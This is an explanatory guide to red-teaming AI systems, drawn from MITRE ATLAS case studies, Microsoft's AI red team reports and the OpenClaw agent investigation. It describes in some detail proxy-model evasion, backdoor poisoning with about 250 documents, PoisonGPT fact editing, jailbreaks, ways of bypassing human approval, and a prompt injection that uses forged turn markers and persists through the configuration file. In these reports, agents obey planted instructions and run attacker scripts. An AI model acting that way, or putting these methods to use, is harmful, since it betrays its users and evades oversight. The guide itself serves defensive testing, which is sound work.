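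For other kinds of input, the limit on d is often practical. An altered piece of malware still has to run, and a fraudulent email still has to persuade its reader. A red team should therefore report which changes it allowed itself. If the rules permit only changes that the retailer's staff would overlook, somebody has to show the staff the altered photographs to check.

### Proxy models and extraction

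An attacker who can only query the target model cannot calculate its gradients, but can calculate a proxy model's gradients and test thousands of attempts on the proxy without paying for queries.

The kettle example also shows why an attack may transfer from the proxy to the original. Two models trained on similar data for the same task often learn similar patterns. Suppose the weights in the fraudster's copy have the same sign as the retailer's for 75% of the pixels. A change designed on the copy then pushes the retailer's score up at 7,500 pixels and down at 2,500, for a net gain of 0.5 instead of 1. The kettle scores −0.3 and the classifier rejects it. If the fraudster doubles the change to 0.02 per pixel, the gain is 1 again and the claim succeeds. With only 50% agreement, the gains and losses would cancel out and the copy would be useless.

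How well an attack transfers from a proxy to the client's system therefore varies. Success on the proxy does not show that the attack works on the client's system, so both exercises ended with a test on the real one.

The early cases in ATLAS include several ways of getting a proxy. In February 2020, Microsoft's Azure red team tested a new product for running AI on devices close to where data is collected (AML.CS0011). The product's model had a publicly available base version, which the team used as a proxy. The team queried this version and built a program that kept altering an image, in ways people could not see, until the model misjudged it.

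Other teams trained a proxy on the target's own outputs, which is a form of extraction. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of the messages it had checked (AML.CS0008). They sent many emails through the filter, trained a proxy on the scores and looked for words that made the proxy rate emails as safer. They then used those words to write malicious emails that the real filter let through.

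The visible scores made the filter much easier to copy. Each email returned a number, generally between 1 and 999, which gives an attacker far more information than a plain "accepted" or "rejected". Removing the scores from the headers would slow an attacker, but would not make the filter harder to fool once someone had a copy. The flaw also has a CVE number, CVE-2019-20634, so the existing list of software vulnerabilities can include at least some weaknesses in AI products.

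Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of their company's malware detectors in 2021 (AML.CS0014). They had what Foundjem and colleagues call grey-box access, or partial knowledge of the model or its training. The product measured certain features of each file on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud. The researchers took the local software apart and learned which features mattered. They trained a proxy model on files the product had already judged, then altered malware to deceive the proxy while keeping its harmful function. Most of the altered files also got past the real detector.

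Extraction can itself be a harm. In 2020, a group at the University of California, Berkeley collected translations from public services and used them to train a model of nearly the same quality as the commercial ones (AML.CS0005). MITRE records this as theft of intellectual property. The group then used its model as a proxy to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text. A report on extraction should give the number of queries, their cost and how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs. The client needs these figures to judge whether copying the model would be cheaper than building one.

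Later work extends both attacks to large language models. Foundjem and colleagues compared ATLAS with research papers and other records, and reported threats that ATLAS lacked, including the copying of commercial language models through their APIs. They also describe attacks that need neither gradients nor a proxy, because the attacker has the model compare candidate inputs and uses its choices to improve the next attempt. Their list is a useful source of ideas for tests, but they used a language model to extract threats from more than 300 papers, so each entry needs checking before a red team relies on it.

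### Frauds against face recognition

The criminals in ATLAS used much simpler methods against face recognition. From 2018, two people in China collected $77 million through false invoices after getting into the Shanghai tax office's system (AML.CS0004). They bought identity details and face photographs on an online black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and an app on modified phones to present the videos as live camera footage.

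One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 (AML.CS0017). He made fake driving licences with stolen personal details and photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie required by ID.me, an identity-verification company. He received at least $3.4 million.

MITRE files both frauds under the same technique as the printed patch, AML.T0015. But the formula for evasion does not describe them well, because the face-matching software may have worked correctly. The video showed the right person, and the selfie matched the licence. The failures were in the checks that the camera footage was live and the document was genuine. A red team that tested only printed patterns against such a system would miss the attacks that cost victims the most money in these records. It should also try a video replay and a forged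 document, if the client has agreed and the law allows it.

### PoisonGPT: a false fact in a downloaded model

Supply-chain tampering, unlike evasion, alters the model itself. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe one such exercise, which the French company Mithril Security carried out in July 2023 (AML.CS0019).

Mithril's researchers downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open language model, from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They edited it to state that the first man on the moon was Yuri Gagarin. They then tested the edited model and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the original name with one letter missing. MITRE says that users could have downloaded this copy and built it into their applications, but does not report that anyone did. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the researchers disclosed the exercise.

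The team made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters one of the tables of weights inside the model. If W is the original table, ROME replaces it with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are two lists of numbers. For an input x to that part of the model, the output changes from Wx to

Wx + u(v · x)

ROME sets v so that the product v · x, a single number, is large when the text concerns the chosen subject and close to zero for most other text. The edited model therefore gives a new answer about the moon landing while the rest of its behaviour stays nearly the same.

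Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen to show how hard the change was to notice, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. They conclude that standard benchmarks would not detect the edit. But ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful statements about groups of people, so nobody would expect it to reveal a false fact about the moon. A buyer who asked the right question would have found the edit at once, but buyers do not know which question to ask.

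A buyer can avoid this problem by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the original developer publishes, since any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. This works only if the buyer knows who the original developer is, and the misspelled name was meant to mislead buyers about that.

### False organisations on Hugging Face

A month after PoisonGPT, a security researcher known as threlfall_hax published an attack in which he registered organisation accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real companies (AML.CS0027). Employees found the accounts, assumed they were official and asked to join. They then uploaded private models, which he could read, copy and replace because he owned the accounts.

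He embedded a remote-control program in a model and uploaded the altered model. The model still worked normally, but loading it started the program, which he had named to look like a training process. The program gave him a connection to the company's systems, where he looked for passwords and access keys.

MITRE lists 16 steps, but he did not carry out all of them. The theft of the models, the removal of the credentials and the search for further models on the company's systems appear only as things an attacker could do. The list also includes a separate demonstration in which he gave a different model false facts, much as in PoisonGPT. A red team's report should separate actions from possibilities more clearly, because a client may otherwise believe the testers took data they never touched.

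The two exercises call for different defences. A false fact shows up only in the model's answers, but hidden code runs as soon as someone loads the file, before anyone has asked the model anything. The client should scan a downloaded file first and open it on an isolated machine, or accept only file formats that store weights and cannot contain programs. Neither measure would have stopped the employees from trusting the account. To prevent that, the company has to register its own name and tell its staff which account is official.

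Criminals have since used the second method. Synacktiv, a French security company, reports that researchers found models on Hugging Face with hidden code that would give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It also warns that downloaded models can have backdoors in their weights.

A tampered download can also be a software package rather than a model. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and gave it the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular program for building AI models (AML.CS0015). For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version through PyPI's installation tool got the malicious package instead of the real component. The attack required no knowledge of AI. The package collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and sent them to the attacker.

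### Scope when the target is a download or a training pipeline

If a test of the retailer's email assistant goes wrong, it mostly affects the retailer. A doctored model on a public site can reach anyone who downloads it, and the retailer cannot consent for those people or for Hugging Face. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes Huynh as saying that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face but had not mentioned that it would upload PoisonGPT. He considered the risk small because the model was weak and Mithril had changed only one fact. He said that in retrospect more coordination "could have been useful".

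A red team can exceed its permission just by looking at a system. Researchers at Trend Micro searched the internet for unprotected registries, which are stores of packaged software, and found more than 8,000 (AML.CS0028). About 70% let outsiders write to them. The researchers downloaded over 20,000 packages containing 1,453 different AI models. An attacker could have replaced a model with an altered one under the same name, and the owner's automatic systems might then have installed it. A red team working for one client may examine that client's registry, but not the thousands of others.

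The safest approach is to keep the test inside the client's systems. The team can set up a private imitation of Hugging Face, place an altered model there and see whether the client's staff or software accepts it. The file can contain code that writes one harmless line to a log, rather than a remote-control program. ATLAS has two good examples of restraint for tests that have to involve the public internet. Researchers bought expired web domains listed in ten large datasets and counted the requests for the missing files instead of supplying poisoned ones (AML.CS0025). Others uploaded an empty software package under a name that chatbots had invented, and recorded more than 30,000 downloads (AML.CS0022).

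A tester can repeat a prompt injection in seconds, but a poisoned document may not affect a model until the next training run, which could be months after the engagement ends. Deleting the document after that run does not remove what the model has learned from it, so the client may have to restore an older model or train a new one. Tests of a training pipeline should therefore use a separate copy of the pipeline, and the rules of engagement should state who will pay for the computing and who will destroy the resulting model.

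The team should also report separately whether the poisoned item entered the dataset, whether it got through filtering, whether the model learned the intended behaviour, and whether that behaviour remained after later training. A client whose filter fails has a weakness to repair even if the poisoned items had no effect in this exercise.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

In a 2020 incident, somebody uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a platform on which security companies share suspicious files (AML.CS0002). Several companies began to classify the copies as ransomware, although most of the copies would not run. MITRE records this as poisoning of the companies' training data. The attacker needed access only to a public platform that the companies trusted.

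Language models learn from much larger collections of public text, so researchers used to assume that an attacker would need a lot of poisoned text. Earlier experiments typically let the attacker control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, released the study in October 2025.

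The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

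Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test it, the researchers gave the models 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what followed:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

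Here p is the probability a model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data would have had to place about 155,000 such documents.

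The number of documents needed was nearly constant, but the strength of the effect varied. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the smallest model ended with an increase of about 240, while the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the four model sizes behaved almost alike.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The fine-tuning result is probably more relevant to a company like the retailer, which would never train a large model from scratch but might adapt one using old customer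 emails.

The figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish backdoor, which is easy to measure and does limited harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

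Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen page into a developer's training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee one page could make it longer. A red team can test how hard this is without training a model, by placing 250 harmless marked documents where the client collects its data and counting how many reach the final dataset after the next collection. If the client's filters raise an alarm only when suspicious text exceeds a certain percentage of the data, the team should recommend an absolute threshold instead.

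## Microsoft's red team: more than 100 generative AI products

Microsoft's AI red team, which carried out the Azure exercises of 2020, has since tested more than 100 generative AI products. In a January 2025 paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues described what the team had learned. An ATLAS case study covers a single attack, so their paper is a better guide to how a permanent team chooses its targets and records its findings.

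Microsoft founded the team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on older kinds of model. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team completed more than 80 operations (engagements). DIGIT reports 67 operations in 2024, so much of the team's experience was recent when the paper came out. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for AI assistants. About three quarters of the targets were models built into other software, where ordinary security flaws matter too.

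In 2021, the team mostly tested application security. Since then, it has increasingly looked for safety problems, which Microsoft defines as illegal or harmful content, such as hate speech or material about self-harm. Security covers stolen data and passwords as well as attacks on the model itself. Microsoft calls the team one of the first in the industry to cover both. The change reflects the products more than the relative danger of the two kinds of problem, because chatbots and image generators produce content for the public and the earlier classifiers did not. Bullwinkel and colleagues count what the team looked for in each operation rather than what it found, so their figures do not show that harmful content is a more common problem than weak security.

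### How the team records a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues break a finding down into five parts. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the team imitates, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user. The tactics, techniques and procedures are what the actor does, listed with their ATT&CK or ATLAS ID numbers whenever possible. The weakness is the flaw that makes the failure possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

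Suppose a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions that cause an AI assistant to add a malicious link when it summarises the recipient's inbox. The scammer is the actor and the hidden instruction is the technique. The weakness is that the model has trouble telling instructions from data, and the impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. Recording the weakness and impact separately is useful because developers can work on either. Better training might make the model ignore the instruction, while a filter that removes links would limit the damage even if the model followed it. The red team's job is to identify the risk, so it leaves this choice to the product's developers.

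Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start planning from the impact, although it comes last in the record. The team first asks what harm the system could cause, then works backwards to how someone could cause it. At the retailer, one possible harm is an undeserved refund, which requires a call to the refund tool. A customer's message, a supplier's manual or a stolen staff account might trigger that call. A team that started from a list of jailbreaks could test whether the assistant can be made to swear and never test the refund tool.

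Knowing what a model can do helps the team shorten the list of attacks to try. A large model may obey instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits, but a small model may not understand it, so testing the small model with encoded prompts would waste time. Some useful abilities also create risk. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak. How a model is used matters as much as what it can do. The same model is far more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

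One drawback of planning from the impact is that people only plan for harms they can imagine. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that real-world outcomes are often hard to anticipate.

### The five published cases

The paper includes five cases, which the table condenses. "ML Model Access" is the older name of the ATLAS tactic AI Model Access.

| Case | Actor | Tactics and techniques | Weakness | Impact |
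|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an image defeats a model's refusals | Adversarial user | ML Model Access: AML.T0040; Defense Evasion: AML.T0051 (LLM Prompt Injection) | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| A language model talks people into a scam | Scammer | ML Model Access: AML.T0040; Defense Evasion: AML.T0054 (LLM Jailbreak) | Insufficient safety training | Financial loss or identity theft |
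| A chatbot answers a user in distress | Distressed user | ML Model Access: AML.T0040; Defense Evasion: "LLM Roleplaying", without a number | Improper safety training | Possible harm to mental health |
| An image generator depicts bosses and secretaries | Average user | ML Model Access: AML.T0040 | Model bias | Content that may reinforce stereotypes |
| A video file makes a server send forged requests | Adversarial user | Reconnaissance: T1595; Initial Access: T1190; Privilege Escalation: T1068 | CWE-918 (server-side request forgery) | Unauthorised privileges |

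In the first case, the model accepted an image and a text prompt together. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions across the image. SC Media says the model gave advice on identity theft. The developers had probably trained the model more thoroughly to refuse typed requests than requests inside images.

For the scam, the team assured a language model that nobody would be harmed and described several persuasion techniques to it. The team then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs so that a person could talk to it. This showed that someone could build an automated scam caller from readily available parts, but the paper describes no trial on potential victims, so the financial loss in the record is a prediction.

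Team members tested the chatbot by holding long conversations in which they played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain what the team was looking for but do not report how often the chatbot responded badly.

The team gave the image generator prompts that did not specify people's gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. It sent each prompt 50 times, because a single picture of a male boss would not establish a pattern, and labelled the people in the images by hand. With 50 images, a measured share has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, so the test could distinguish a 90% share of male bosses from an even split, but not a 55% share. The paper includes four representative images but no totals, so readers cannot judge how strong the bias was. The team would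 also need to decide whether to compare the totals with an even split or with the actual share of men among bosses.

The last case is an ordinary software flaw. An application that used AI to process videos relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The team uploaded a malicious m3u8 file, a playlist that lists the addresses of a video's pieces. These addresses can be inside the company's network, which the server can reach but an outsider cannot. The server sends the request on the attacker's behalf, and the reply may contain details of internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

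### What the mappings leave out

The forgery case has the clearest record. Its three ATT&CK techniques describe successive steps of the attack, and its CWE number identifies a known type of flaw, so a developer knows what to repair. The team could also have cited ATLAS, which has an entry for exploiting public-facing applications (AML.T0049), but ATT&CK was enough because nothing in the attack depended on the model.

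The image and scam cases have the same weakness and tactic, but the image case is listed as prompt injection and the scam case as a jailbreak. Both are jailbreaks because both attacks defeated the model's safety training, and the paper's title for the image case calls it jailbreaking. Counting jailbreaks by their ATLAS number would miss the image case.

The distressed-user case fits ATLAS badly because a person who asks a chatbot for help is not trying to evade any defence. The technique "LLM Roleplaying" seems to describe the testers, who played the user, rather than the user. The only technique listed in the bias case is access to the model through an API, which means little more than sending it a prompt.

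These gaps exist because the catalogues classify attackers' aims and methods. When there is no attacker, a red team should leave the technique blank and classify the finding by its impact. Microsoft's team takes its categories of harmful content from the company's Responsible AI Standard, an internal set of requirements. The client must also understand that a blank field does not make the finding less serious. If the retailer ranked its problems by the number of ATLAS techniques involved, bias would come last, however much harm it did.

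The five records also have no place for the number of attempts, the success rate or the model version, and they do not separate observed harm from possible harm. A team that adopts Microsoft's format should add these details and that distinction.

### Failures without an attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when someone gets it through a jailbreak. They complain that most AI safety research still assumes a hostile user. People increasingly bring personal problems to chatbots. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that nearly one in five health conversations with Copilot involve people assessing their own symptoms.

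Accidental failures also require a different kind of test. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives dangerous advice about a cleaning product in 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations. With 20,000 conversations a month, about 20 customers would receive it. But a team that held 50 test conversations would have a 95% chance of missing the failure, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a jailbreak, by contrast, one success may be enough to show that a determined person can get the forbidden answer.

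The team can't hold thousands of conversations by hand for every product, so it uses automation, mainly its own free tool PyRIT. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which can also supply thousands of prompts. Other teams at Microsoft run benchmarks to measure harms that someone has already defined, while the red team looks for new kinds of harm and for problems specific to one application. Before testing the scam caller, for example, the red team had to work out how someone might misuse a persuasive model and what a failure would look like.

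Red-team findings can later become benchmarks. Since the distressed-user case, Microsoft has adopted a Sensitive Interactions Policy, with extra safeguards for young people. It has also joined an industry group that hopes to develop shared benchmarks for crisis prevention and for unqualified advice from AI. Developers could use such benchmarks to compare models, which they can't do with the published case.

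### Simple attacks and gradient-based ones

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Computing gradients takes a lot of processing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide. Many effective attacks involve software outside the model. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the application's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to copy users' private data. The team wrote all of these prompts by hand. Gradients computed on the model alone would not have revealed what the surrounding code could do.

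Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that had apparently got past a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping images or stretching a company's logo. Hand-written jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the strings of characters that gradient methods produce.

This is good evidence of what attackers do, but weaker evidence of which attacks work best. People may share hand-written jailbreaks because they are easier to understand and adapt. The team's experience comes from one company's products, and the paper gives no success rates for either kind of attack. Testing the claim would require published success rates for both kinds, used on the same models with the same goals and budget. Access is also less of an obstacle than it seems, since an attack developed on an open model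 may transfer to a closed one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation suggests that the claim may not hold forever. They think criminals avoid resource-intensive attacks because simple jailbreaks still work on most models. Developers can make jailbreaks harder through repeated rounds of red teaming and repair, as Microsoft did with Phi-3. If simple attacks stop working, a well-funded attacker will have a reason to try resource-intensive ones. A red team should therefore start with simple attacks but not call a valuable system robust just because they failed.

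### When people have to judge the results

Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models can score other models' answers well on simple questions, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but less reliably on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An answer about a toxic chemical may sound alarming but be useless, or it may contain a dangerous detail that only a chemist would notice. In several operations, the team asked specialists to assess material that neither its members nor a language model could evaluate.

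The team also tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that this holds for languages with less training data. Translating the test prompts is also not enough, because people in different countries disagree about what counts as harmful.

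The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to draft guidelines for conversations with distressed users. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky answers, and rank the possible harm to the user by severity. This makes testers more likely to agree when they judge the same conversation.

Microsoft now seeks some of this expertise outside the company. It argues in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team has all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge it needs. Its External Red Team Alliance, launched in July 2026, includes 18 universities. NYU (2026) reports that one of its research groups received an unrestricted gift of $25,000 as part of the initiative.

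People who judge results may have to read or watch a lot of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams need mental health resources and procedures that let members stop when necessary. They say Microsoft's team follows research on wellbeing, but they do not describe the team's procedures, so other teams will have to set their own limits on exposure. Automatic scoring might help by handling the obvious cases, so that people review only the doubtful ones.

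### Failures of agents

In April 2025, the team published a list of ways in which AI agents fail. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the list separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse. It includes harms without an attacker, such as an agent serving some users worse than others without being told to. The list therefore covers findings that the team had struggled to map to ATLAS.

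The first version relied heavily on interviews and predictions. After a year of testing agents in use, the team added seven entries, described in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Several concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The table's last column gives invented examples for the retailer.

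| New failure | Mechanism | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from outside contains hidden instructions | A downloaded delivery tool tells the agent to copy addresses |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task replace the agent's goal | A "returns checklist" makes the agent approve every return |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions, and another agent believes it | The email agent claims to be the finance agent |
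| Visual attack | An agent that operates a screen reads text that people overlook | Tiny text on a supplier's page changes an order |
| Session contamination | Early data biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | A customer mentions a false "refund policy" and relies on it later |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A malicious tool server overrides the behaviour of trusted ones | A weather tool changes how the agent uses the refund tool |
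| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, memory or approval rules | The agent explains which refunds need no approval |

All seven involve an adversary, although the team's earlier work had shifted towards safety. Capability disclosure, which may look the least serious, can help an attacker exploit an agent. An agent's leaked prompt can reveal which tools to misuse and how to avoid approval, while a chatbot's leaked prompt mostly embarrasses the company. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the team could often get just by asking the agent.

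The team most consistently exploited ways to bypass human approval. Sometimes users had grown tired of approval requests and accepted them without much thought. Sometimes the model decided when to request approval, and the team influenced that decision. In other cases, the team split a harmful action into small steps that each seemed harmless. Microsoft recommends that fixed rules determine when approval is necessary, and that requests show the actual tool calls rather than the agent's description of them. NVIDIA's team had warned about careless approvals five months earlier. Microsoft reports only that the bypasses occurred at "very high frequency", without giving the number of agents or attempts. It also says that the year's testing disproved some of its earlier predictions, but not which ones.

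The team has become busier, running more than 100 operations in 2025, according to Microsoft. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. Most releases probably do not get their own operation, although the periods differ and one operation can cover several products.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, one way to spread the team's findings further. It lets a product's engineers turn a finding into an automatic test that reruns whenever they change the agent. Tests can cover ordinary use as well as attacks, and they check what the agent did with its tools. Engineers can run a test repeatedly and set a pass mark, such as safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs.

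Microsoft gives that figure as an illustration, and it would be far too low for the retailer's refund tool. If the agent behaves safely in 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.8⁵). A test with few runs is also unreliable. An agent that is safe in only 70% of attempts would still pass a ten-run test with an 80% pass mark about 38% of the time.

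The second tool, Clarity, gives developers questions to answer about a product before they build it. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always come from early design mistakes, such as giving an agent a tool without thinking through what could go wrong. This supports Majumdar and colleagues' case for examining a system before building it.

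## The OpenClaw agent: MITRE's investigation of February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and message through chat apps. MITRE (2026) reports that it clears inboxes, sends emails, manages calendars and checks users in for flights. To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts and files. If given a command-line tool, it can also run almost any program on the machine. Some ATLAS records still use its earlier name, ClawdBot.

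OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, divides the product into parts that a tester can examine separately. The runtime runs sessions and tool calls. The gateway checks who is connecting and routes messages. Channel integrations link the gateway to WhatsApp, Slack and other chat services. ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give the agent new abilities. Owners manage the agent through a control page in a web browser.

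MITRE investigated OpenClaw because the agent acts without continuous human oversight, and its rapid adoption and growing number of integrations made its weaknesses hard to track. Between 25 January and 3 February 2026, security researchers reported four attacks. MITRE mapped them to ATLAS and published its report, the first in a series on agents, on 9 February.

### Vendors' claims about the investigation

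MITRE's report on OpenClaw documents four cases and seven new techniques. In the ATLAS data file, MITRE classes all four cases as exercises. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly carried out two of them, and the security companies DepthFirst and HiddenLayer carried out one each. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) gives the same numbers but refers to "four confirmed attack cases", which suggests that criminals were responsible.

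MITRE describes seven techniques as unique to OpenClaw but does not list them separately. The report's table of techniques includes several that ATLAS already had in September 2025, such as Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081). Four techniques in the case studies have a creation date of 30 January 2026, so they are likely candidates: Escape to Host (AML.T0105), Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106), Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) and AI Agent (AML.T0108), which means using someone's agent as a channel for commands. The first three could apply to almost any software, so "new to ATLAS" would describe them better than "unique to OpenClaw".

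Other claims are accurate with some qualification. MITRE's report mentions CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let a malicious link take over a user's machine. It also mentions hundreds of control pages visible on the internet, but does not say how many of them O'Reilly entered.

The report is less reliable on O'Reilly's second attack, in which he published a poisoned skill on the marketplace. According to the report, the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but MITRE explains in the case study (AML.CS0049) that he inflated the count with a script and that 16 people ran the skill in the first eight hours. The case study also names ClawdBot as the target, although its steps describe people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A red team that cites this case as evidence about OpenClaw should mention the difference.

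### From an exposed control page to root access

O'Reilly's first attack (AML.CS0048) began with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. MITRE lists ten steps, and he carried out seven of them.

| Step | What he did | Tactic | Technique | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the title of the control page | Reconnaissance | AML.T0000 | Pages open to the internet |
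| 2 | Got past the login on some pages | Initial Access | AML.T0049 | A badly configured proxy, which relays outside traffic |
| 3 | Read access keys in the configuration file | Credential Access | AML.T0083 | Keys stored in plain text |
| 4 | Gave the agent instructions in its chat window | Execution | AML.T0051.001 | An agent that obeys whoever uses the page |
| 5 | Asked for the file containing its system prompt | Discovery | AML.T0069.002 | The same obedience, plus file access |
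| 6 | Had it list its settings, which held more secrets | Credential Access | AML.T0098 | The same obedience, plus a command line |
| 7 | Had it run commands with full administrator (root) rights | Privilege Escalation | AML.T0053 | A command line with excessive rights |

The root access was inside a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. The last three steps are things he could have done next: altering the chat history, copying private conversations and sending messages in the owner's name.

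The first three steps are conventional security failures, and they were enough for an attacker to steal keys for Anthropic's models and for Telegram and Slack. From step 4 onwards, the agent did roughly what it would have done for its owner. It could not tell that the person at the control page was a stranger, so better safety training would probably not have helped much. Because the login check was missing, the attacker could use an otherwise useful feature to run commands.

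MITRE labels step 4 indirect prompt injection, although it describes O'Reilly prompting the agent directly. The direct sub-technique (AML.T0051.000) would fit better. A tester who filtered ATLAS for indirect injection would find this case even though it involves no poisoned document.

### From a web page to remote control

HiddenLayer's attack (AML.CS0051) needed no access to the control page. The researchers read OpenClaw's public code and found the markers that separate a tool's result from a user's message. They then set up a website with a plausible address and put hidden instructions and a malicious script on it. These preparations are the first eight of MITRE's 18 steps, and the table shows the other ten.

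| Step | What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The user mistook the site for an official OpenClaw page | Defense Evasion | AML.T0074 |
| 10 | The user asked for a summary, and the agent fetched the page | Initial Access | AML.T0078 |
| 11 | The model followed the page's hidden instructions | Execution | AML.T0051.001 |
| 12 | Forged markers and false reasoning got past its safety training | Defense Evasion | AML.T0054 |
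| 13 | The agent downloaded the script and ran it | Execution | AML.T0053 |
| 14 | The script added instructions to a configuration file | Persistence | AML.T0081 |
| 15 | The altered system prompt took effect when the user returned | Execution | AML.T0051.000 |
| 16 | Every new conversation contained the instructions | Persistence | AML.T0080.001 |
| 17 | When greeted, the agent fetched the attacker's tasks and did them | Command and Control | AML.T0108 |
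| 18 | The user could no longer trust the agent | Impact | AML.T0112.000 |

The forged markers made it look as though the web page had ended and the user had replied, approving the script, although the user had asked only for a summary. The page also included text that resembled the model's own reasoning.

Control alternates between the model and ordinary software. The model runs the script in step 13, but the script edits a file in step 14 without the model. OpenClaw then adds that file's text to its system prompt, so the model treats the attacker's text as standing instructions from its owner. Step 17 illustrates the iterate/pivot loop in NVIDIA's kill chain, because the attacker can change the tasks without getting the user to visit the site again.

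A defender could break this path without making the model any better at spotting injections. If the command-line tool required approval for every download, the user could refuse at step 13. If the script had no permission to edit the configuration file, it could not use that file to persist, but it could still do damage while it ran. A red team should test these two controls separately by having the agent run a harmless script that tries to add one marked line to the file.

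### Attack-flow diagrams and choke points

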